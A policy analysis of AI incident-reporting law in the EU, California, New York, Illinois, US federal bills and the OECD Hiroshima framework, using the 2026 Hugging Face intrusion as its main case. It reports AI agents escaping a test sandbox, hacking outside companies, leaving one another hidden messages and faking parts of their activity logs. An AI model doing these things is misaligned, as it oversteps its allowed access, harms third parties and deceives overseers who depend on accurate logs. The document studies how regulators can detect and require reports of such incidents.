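The EU's Code of Practice meets some of California's reporting requirements but not others. None of its deadlines is longer than California's 15-day deadline, but its shortest is two days, and California requires developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. The Code also has no general duty to report a model that deceives its developer but harms nobody. An official who compared the texts line by line would have to refuse to accept EU reports in place of California's, but one who compared outcomes, as securities regulators often do, might accept the EU's reports on deaths and injuries and keep the state's own rules on deception and emergencies. A clause for foreign rules should therefore allow a regulator to accept foreign reports for one kind of incident at a time.

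The gap is wider in the other direction. The EU could not rely on SB 53 for reports of stolen weights, breaches of fundamental rights, or most single deaths, and a report filed on day 15 would miss nearly every EU deadline. A report filed within New York's 72-hour limit would meet every EU deadline except the two-day one for critical infrastructure.

A foreign regime would also have to meet some conditions that the state clauses leave out. California does not require proof that federal officials can keep information confidential or that they will enforce their own rules, presumably because state and federal agencies work within one legal system and can turn to the same courts. A foreign rule would be harder to enforce, because California's Attorney General would have to prove in a Californian court that a company had broken, say, a Japanese standard, perhaps with evidence that only Japanese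 officials held. The foreign regulator would have to agree to help, as Australia required of home regulators when it exempted foreign financial firms. The regime would need to be fairly stable too, or at least come with a promise of notice before it changed.

New York's copying rule would be the most useful part to borrow. Suppose Canada passed an incident-reporting law and designated the RAISE Act as a substitute. A developer would file its report in New York within 72 hours and simultaneously send a copy to Canada's regulator. New York's officials would not have to pass anything to a foreign government, so the two regulators could start without a confidentiality arrangement. Canadian officials would still need one to ask New York what its investigation had found. Because the copy would come from the company, they would also want a way to confirm that it was complete.

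Canada would also have to consider whether the New York law would remain in force. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it is more likely than California's to withstand a legal claim that it burdens trade between states, because it covers only models with a link to New York. Congress could also override either law.

### The federal position in December 2026

The federal government's main arrangement is voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors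 by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will thus have auditors a year before Illinois requires any, but must hire them before the minimum standards are due. The announced steps give foreign regulators no role and no right to see an audit. The Accord as it stands would probably not count as a substitute under the state clauses, which require a federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets standards for incident reports. If a federal agency issued such standards as guidance, the states could consider them.

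Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has welcomed the Accord but says one company backing out of its promises would be enough to endanger the public. He wants a federal minimum that states may exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Congress is considering three main proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

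The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill closest to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would still do more harm than good because of its effect on state law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

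The longer draft was also the only one of these texts with a known section on allies. Under it, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have formed coalitions with "like-minded governments", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The coalitions would have promoted American standards and shared good practice in cybersecurity, which falls short of exchanging incident reports. Accounts of the FRONTIER Act mention no role for foreign regulators.

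Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Published descriptions do not suggest that a foreign test would count towards approval, or that allies would see the application. The approval requirement alone would not trigger the state clauses, because they depend on incident reports.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It also has no reported provision for foreign regulators, but officials working inside a developer would have far more information to share with an ally than federal officials have now.

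Supporters of any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be high on the agenda but suggest that the states may move faster.

Until Congress acts, no American office can both demand incident reports from every frontier developer and represent the country to its allies. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing institute. It has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but these are voluntary, and no statute establishes CAISI. Federal policy towards foreign users can also change abruptly. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to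 block non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

The state offices can demand reports but were not set up to deal with foreign governments. California and Illinois list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as the permitted recipients of an incident report. New York's law lets the state's AI office send reports, and its summaries of internal-use risks, to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The law does not define the phrase, so a foreign regulator might qualify. New York also exempts the reports it shares from public-records requests, but that exemption applies only under New York law. A British or Japanese regulator would have to show that it could protect the report under its own country's law.

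## One incident under several laws

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI notified the European Commission. California's emergency office later said that state law did not require a report, although OpenAI has its headquarters there. The incident is the clearest example so far of how European and American rules apply to the same facts.

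### Who told whom, and when

Hugging Face made the first public statement on 16 July, announcing that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that at that point the company could not tell which model had attacked it and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

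OpenAI's staff found the models' activity after a security alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 21 July OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public. In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later, it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Much of the legal argument depends on the difference between the two models.

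Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials on 31 July, OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before going public. Anthropic had announced a day earlier that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic reviewed its own activity in the days after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted the review.

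In California, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

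OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had given access, published their own findings about the models' behaviour. No law required either report. OpenAI limited the outside review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

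California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, whereas a breach of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

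The number of incidents is in dispute. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI's own account of its tests, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The two totals may count different things, because no law yet defines a loss of control that injures nobody. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

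The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If so, the tests directly affected an allied government, and neither the EU's rules nor California's required anyone to tell Australia.

### California's law covers the model but requires an injury

SB 53 covers unreleased models that pass its computing threshold, so it did not matter that OpenAI had never released the research model. The difficulty was that the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires harm. The New York and Illinois laws, which were not yet in force, share that definition.

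*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to the incident one trigger at a time. Three of the four triggers require at least a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth, on deception, requires a developer to report only if the incident meets all three of its elements.

First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable in July, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August report strengthened the case by finding that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

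The second element excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and had not set out to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. The wording favours their reading, since the exclusion is for a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of one behaviour can produce another.

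Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to meet, because the incident caused limited financial harm, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models make a loss of control possible. This general warning about capabilities could help show that the element is met, but it is weaker than evidence that this deception made a catastrophe more likely.

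The emergency office's conclusion is therefore defensible, though it came 16 days before METR published its evidence of deception. Arnold and Llerena object more to the law's design than to the result. A developer does not have to report until it has established that a model was deceptive and that the risk was catastrophic, but governments want the report so that they can find out whether those things are true.

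State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed it but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### Two readings of EU law

Whether a model has been released matters much more in Europe. Küsters, an analyst at the think tank CEP, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage was unreleased, and the test was internal. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

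Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI says that the research model drove the main intrusion, but that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Sol's involvement makes the incident hard to exclude from a duty to report serious incidents involving marketed models. If only the research model had been involved, the same break-in would have been much harder to bring under Article 55. The Commission's narrow exemption for internal processes also somewhat supports wider coverage.

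Even on this reading, the harm must count as serious, and whether a cyberattack meets the Act's definition is open to dispute. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, a first report would have been due by 25 July, five days after the company made the connection to Hugging Face. The Commission knew by 21 July, but public accounts do not establish whether it had received a formal report or only a briefing. The notice does not settle the legal question, because a company may report out of caution, particularly when the Commission is about to gain the power to fine it.

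News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported a second incident to the Commission. From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to post messages to one another. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the company then reported it to the Commission, though it was unclear under which duty and on what date. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki incident. It adds that the company filed no formal report on a third incident, at the software registry RubyGems.

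The conflict may come from an ambiguous answer. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answering questions about the wiki on 7 September. He confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he did not specify the incident in the quoted words, so he could have meant the report on Hugging Face. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable, because it is later and distinguishes the three incidents. Officials in Canada or Australia will need a better channel than press briefings if journalists in Brussels cannot establish which incident a report covers.

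### Data-breach law puts the duty on the victim

Older data breach laws cover only incidents that involve personal data. Under the GDPR, an organisation that controls personal data has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. California requires hacked companies to disclose breaches of personal information. According to KQED, AI developers have no comparable duty to make AI incidents public.

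Both laws would have required Hugging Face to give notice, and only if the intruder had reached personal data. Its later investigation found that the only customer content involved was five datasets that appeared to be connected with cybersecurity tests. If those contained no personal data, neither law required a notice about them. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected, so it had no such breach to report either.

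These laws also work badly here because they are designed for criminal intruders who will never file a report, so they obtain information only from the victim. In July, the company behind the intruding agents had better records than the victim, Hugging Face, which spent several days not knowing whose models had attacked it.

### If someone steals the weights

Stolen weights are an even harder case for the state laws. Suppose that on 1 March 2027, when all three state incident rules are in force, a developer discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of one of its released models but taken no personal data. The table shows the latest date for a first report both if nobody has been hurt and if the theft has already led to an injury that the developer discovers on the same day.

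| Rules | Nobody hurt | Someone injured |
|---|---|---|
| EU, developer follows the Code of Practice | 6 March | 6 March |
| EU, developer has not signed the Code | Disputed, and no fixed date | Without undue delay if the injury is serious |
| California | No report | 16 March |
| New York | No report | 4 March |
| Illinois | No report | 4 March |

The states require no report in the first case because of their injury condition. Arnold and Llerena would remove that condition for model theft.

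Suppose the thief uses the copy to attack a hospital on 1 June, a patient dies, and the developer learns of the death that day. The theft has arguably resulted in a death, so the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 4 June and to California by 16 June. The EU's AI Office would have known about the theft since 6 March, 90 days before the first state deadline. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Without such an agreement, the Office might not have passed on a warning that American officials needed.

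If the model copies its own weights out of the company, the EU deadline is still five days, but the American states could now require a report even without an injury, provided that the model deceived its developer and thereby showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an outsider steals an unreleased model, the EU duty would not apply either on Küsters's reading, and none of these governments would be entitled to a report. Unreleased models are often a developer's most capable, and so the most valuable to a thief.

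### GovAI's seven recommendations

After the summer's incidents, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of September 2026, proposed changes to the EU and state rules. GovAI, a research organisation, observes that the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that policymakers:

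1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an AI agent's actions
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly
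7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

The second recommendation would settle the argument between Küsters and Bastians and Herbosch for later incidents. It matters most in Europe, since the state laws already apply to internal models. The third recommendation addresses the limits that OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood Research. EU law does not require an outside investigation, even after a reportable incident, or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another.

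Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face identify the company behind the attack sooner. It would also help allied governments, because an AI agent can run on servers in one country, use a website in a second and damage a company in a third.

### Should developers report near misses?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. The Hugging Face attack was more than a near miss, because it harmed a company. Under California's law, however, it has the same status as a near miss, because it injured nobody. A legislature that wants such events reported can either require reports of near misses or broaden the harms that count, and the second may be easier to write into law.

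Officials worry about receiving too many reports. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, makes a similar argument. Arnold and Llerena reply that the states currently require little more than a date and a brief summary, so a wider duty would add little work. Developers could also report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate, and regulators could stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understood it well.

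OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents suggests that a regulator could handle the volume of reports. A small specialist office could manage even several hundred short reports a year. Deciding what counts as one report is harder. A regulator could count DseWiki once, 3,103 times (once per agent) or 14,666 times (once per edit), and two regulators that counted differently could not compare their totals.

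Companies also fear that what they report will be used as evidence against them. California's lawsuit supports this fear, because it uses OpenAI's own count against the company. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer may skimp on risk assessments if an assessment triggers the duty to report and there is no standard for how thorough it must be. They would therefore set minimum requirements. Kolt and colleagues suggested liability safe harbours in 2024, and GovAI now wants governments to pilot them.

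A safe harbour would need to protect the report but not the reported conduct, or a negligent company could escape liability by confessing. A safe harbour might not have helped OpenAI anyway, since the company gave its figure to investigators and not through a reporting scheme. The protection is weaker still across borders, because the Code of Practice's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing does not bind a court in San Francisco. Before Brussels passed a report to California, the two would have to agree whether the Attorney General could use it in a lawsuit.

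The third objection concerns security. A useful account of a near miss may describe an unrepaired flaw, which anyone who obtained the report could exploit. Arnold and Llerena propose that a developer send a simple notice first, then the details once it has dealt with the problem. They also want clear rules on confidentiality. California already exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley.

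Delay is risky, however, because other companies may have the same flaw. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the vulnerabilities its models had found and notified the owners of other services whose accounts the models had used. A reporting law could require both steps immediately, so that those who can fix the flaws get the technical details early while other governments receive only a short warning.

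## The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a voluntary questionnaire on AI risk management that organisations in dozens of countries can answer publicly. The OECD runs it for the G7, and it is a working example of a shared reporting standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have taken part. However, a regulator could not rely on their reports alone, because they describe general practices and appear too seldom.

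### From a code of conduct to a form

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. Its best-known product is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which the G7 issued on 30 October 2023, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. A guide for companies, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), lists the code's eleven actions. Developers should:

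1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release
2. find and address vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release
3. publish their systems' capabilities, limits, and appropriate and inappropriate uses
4. work towards responsible information sharing and incident reporting
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders
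7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
8. prioritise research and investment that reduce risks
9. prioritise AI for problems such as climate change, health and education
10. support international technical standards
11. control the data that goes into their models, and protect personal data and intellectual property

At first, nobody outside a company could tell whether it followed the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers promised a way to monitor compliance and then asked the OECD to design one. The OECD tested a draft form with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished version on 7 February 2025.

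Governments that support the process can join its Friends Group, which began in May 2024. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU as members, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Membership shows political support but does not oblige companies to report. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the eligibility rules excluded organisations based in 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. A participant must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has endorsed the OECD's recommendation on AI.

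### What a developer fills in

The first version of the form had 39 questions in seven sections. The table follows the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which links each section to actions in the code.

| Section | Questions | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
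| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Labelling and tracing AI-generated content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Developers answered nearly all of these questions in free text, with no page limit. The OECD publishes every report in full under the submitting organisation's name, so participants must leave out anything confidential.

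The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out the other rules. An organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate, and complete the form at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD may ask for non-public supporting information. Its only penalty is to remove an organisation from its list, which it can do if the organisation reports late, gives inaccurate information or acts contrary to its report.

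Most of the framework's questions are about the company as a whole. A developer does not have to give test results for a named model or list its incidents, so OpenAI could answer every question without mentioning the attack on Hugging Face. Reports are due yearly, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published their first on 15 April 2025 and their next on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months later. The OECD was replacing the form for part of that time, which may explain the delay. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by comparison, developers generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

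### One question, two answers

The form's first question was how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable risks". A foreign regulator would want this answer early, because it should show what would make a developer hold back a model.

OpenAI answered at length in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The company must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches "High" capability in one of the risk categories it tracks, and before further developing a model that reaches "Critical". OpenAI also sorts risks of all kinds, from legal compliance to security, into those it accepts, those it must reduce, and those that it must avoid or that require a redesign.

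In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answered with a single sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety work. Anthropic answered most of the form this way.

The two answers show that each company has a documented approach to risk and where to find it, but not whether the companies would treat the same model in the same way. OpenAI's answer does not specify which test results would make a capability "High", and Anthropic's gives no levels. Anthropic's hub may well contain more detail than OpenAI's answer, but the company can revise it at any time, so someone who follows the link in December 2026 may not find what Anthropic was reporting in April 2025.

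One yes-or-no question in the same section was whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. Both companies answered yes. These answers are easy to compare but give little information, since a company that reads one outside report a year could also answer yes.

### Who has reported

The OECD's list shows 19 reports by 23 April 2025 and 25 by the end of that year. In May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the form, which required new reports. It published the first 31 of these on 2 October 2026 and four more by 19 November. Sixteen of the 25 original participants had reported again by then.

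Meta and xAI have never filed a report. Meta also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so officials abroad have no report from it in either of the two common formats. France's Mistral AI promised a Hiroshima report when version 2.0 came out, according to the OECD (2026), but was not on the list by 19 November. Amazon made the same promise, but its only report dates from October 2025 and is now old enough for the OECD to delist the company. No Chinese developer has taken part, and the eligibility rules probably exclude them.

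Few of the participants train frontier models. Of the 31 organisations in the October group, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and perhaps Canada's Cohere could need the kind of oversight the EU and the American states have set up. The others include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Nine of the 31 were French, whereas no French organisation had reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and probably encouraged its companies to join.

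### What researchers learned from the first round

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. They found that many organisations were using more sophisticated methods to evaluate risk, including adversarial testing and AI-based tools. Large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices than others, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole (OECD, 2025). The analysis relies on companies' own accounts, so it is better evidence of what they consider good practice than of what they do.

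Hersey (2025) wrote in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* for MLex that the reports also varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. Hersey noticed that participants emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A voluntary form may therefore collect better answers because a binding law exists elsewhere.

The most detailed outside assessment is by Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research organisations in Washington. They read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, received 110 responses to a survey, and interviewed companies, civil society groups and people who had designed the form. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the whole AI field. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one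 of the researchers has since taken a job at Amazon Web Services.

Writing the reports made companies coordinate departments, agree on terms and decide who was responsible for what, and many valued this as much as the finished document, according to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*. Bogen and colleagues add that a report can help a company's reputation and give business customers a basis for comparing suppliers. Regulators gain less, because a company may improve its internal organisation without telling outsiders anything useful.

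The reports were difficult to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused on its models. Many did not distinguish measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out. The organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard worked.

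Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under intense public scrutiny might give less detail than others, although they have the staff to give more. These companies already publish policies and model documentation, and the form let them link to these instead of answering. Anthropic's report fits this pattern. Linking saves the company work but leaves readers to make comparisons themselves.

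Some companies did not know whether they were filling in the form for regulators, customers or the public, or how much they should disclose. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the form submitted a report.

Among developers, easier comparison would benefit only those with strong safety practices. Bogen and colleagues summarise interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. As long as reporting is voluntary, the OECD has to take such objections seriously, because companies can leave.

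### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It keeps the same seven sections, but many questions now combine tick boxes with free text. Respondents also state whether they develop models, build applications or use other companies' systems, and the form marks the questions recommended for each role. New questions cover AI agents.

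To answer the question on classifying risks in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a developer ticks one box if it has capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards and another if it follows an outside framework such as the EU's Code. It then explains in its own words when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable". Readers can now count the developers that have thresholds, but they still depend on the written explanations to find out whether one developer's threshold is higher than another's.

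Some of the new checkboxes would be useful to allied governments. A developer can report whether a national testing institute took part in its red-teaming, and whether public authorities have access to its incident-reporting channels always or only when relevant. Another question lists security measures for testing, including isolated environments and limits on outbound internet access. A tick shows that a measure exists, but a regulator would also need to know how well it works, given that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

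The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) reports the first results from the tick boxes. It found that 26 of the 31 organisations built or used AI agents. Of these, 20 had specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight assessed the whole system around the model, including the tools and data it could reach. With the old form, researchers would have had to infer such figures from written answers of very different lengths.

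These changes follow several recommendations by Bogen and colleagues, who had asked for a mix of structured and open questions and for guidance suited to each role. The OECD did not adopt their proposal that reports state which parts had been externally audited, by whom and with what findings. Bogen and colleagues had also suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations with fewer resources, so that the main form could stay as demanding as it was, but the OECD simplified the main form instead.

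It did so to attract small firms, which lack the compliance teams that large companies have. Only 25 organisations reported in the first year, which Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* calls modest. A wider membership has some value for frontier oversight. Companies that build on a frontier model may notice faults its developer has missed. If they learn to ask for a Hiroshima report before buying, developers also have a commercial reason to write a good one.

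On balance, though, widening the form probably makes it less useful for overseeing frontier models. When the OECD reports that 20 of 26 organisations have a certain practice, a tiny consultancy counts as much as Google, so readers learn little from the figure about the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe. The OECD's site lets readers browse the reports by keyword, country and period, but not filter for model developers. Including questions that a transport operator can answer also leaves less room for questions about model weights or dangerous capabilities. A short extra section for frontier developers would solve much of this problem without excluding anyone. The OECD could try this after its next analysis, which will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

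### Could a Hiroshima report satisfy a legal duty?

The framework overlaps considerably with European rules. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the Code of Practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that EU requirements covered the subject of 80% of the form's questions, and that 58% of these, or a little under half of all the questions, were strongly or partly aligned. CeSIA concludes that a company can reuse its EU evidence to write a Hiroshima report. The AI Office could not necessarily accept a Hiroshima report in return, because the EU documents contain confidential test results on particular models and the public form does not. The OECD also warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

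A Hiroshima report could still replace a small part of an EU filing. The AI Office could accept the report's answers on governance, staff training and security policy as background to a safety framework. A developer that has not signed the Code could cite the same answers when explaining how it complies with the Act. It would still have to give the AI Office details of its models' risks and report any serious incidents.

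The American state laws leave even less room for a Hiroshima report to replace a required one. Their substitution clauses cover only federal rules, and in California and New York the clauses apply only to incident reports, for which the Hiroshima form has no procedure. Substitution would also save developers little work, because a company can link to its published safety framework in its Hiroshima report.

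Japan is a more promising place to start. Its government helped create the framework, still treats reporting as voluntary, and has published a guide to answering the form question by question. If Japan made reporting compulsory, it could accept the public report for general information about a company and ask for the rest separately. The law would have to add at least three things:

- Verification. An auditor or a testing institute would check selected answers against internal records, and the developer would state which answers had been checked. The OECD could continue to publish reports without becoming an inspector.
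- Deadlines. A developer would update its report before releasing a significantly more capable model and after a major incident, as well as once a year. Bogen and colleagues propose similar triggers for the voluntary form. Urgent incidents would still need their own notice within days.
- A confidential part. The developer would send test results, security details and information about unreleased models directly to the regulator. The OECD can already request non-public information, but it has no power to act on what it learns.

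Under such a law, a developer would write one public report for all countries and a confidential annex for each regulator that required one. If several allies used the same headings for the annex, the developer could reuse most of the text in each one. The allies could agree on those headings before they agreed to show one another the contents.

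## A common incident report and common triggers

The Hiroshima form describes a developer's general practices and has no procedure for reporting an incident. For one government to usefully warn another, both need a form they understand in the same way and a rule for when to send it. The OECD published a form in 2025, and a research team proposed a rule in 2026. Neither is ready for frontier models, because the form leaves some of the most important facts optional and so far only the team that proposed the rule has tested it.

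### The OECD's form

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 fields, only seven of them mandatory, in eight groups. They started with 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its product recalls portal, its AI Incidents Monitor (which collects cases from the news), and the AI Incident Database (a separate public collection). They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others.

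| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how AI was related to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; misuse of the system |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; OECD AI principles concerned |
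| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

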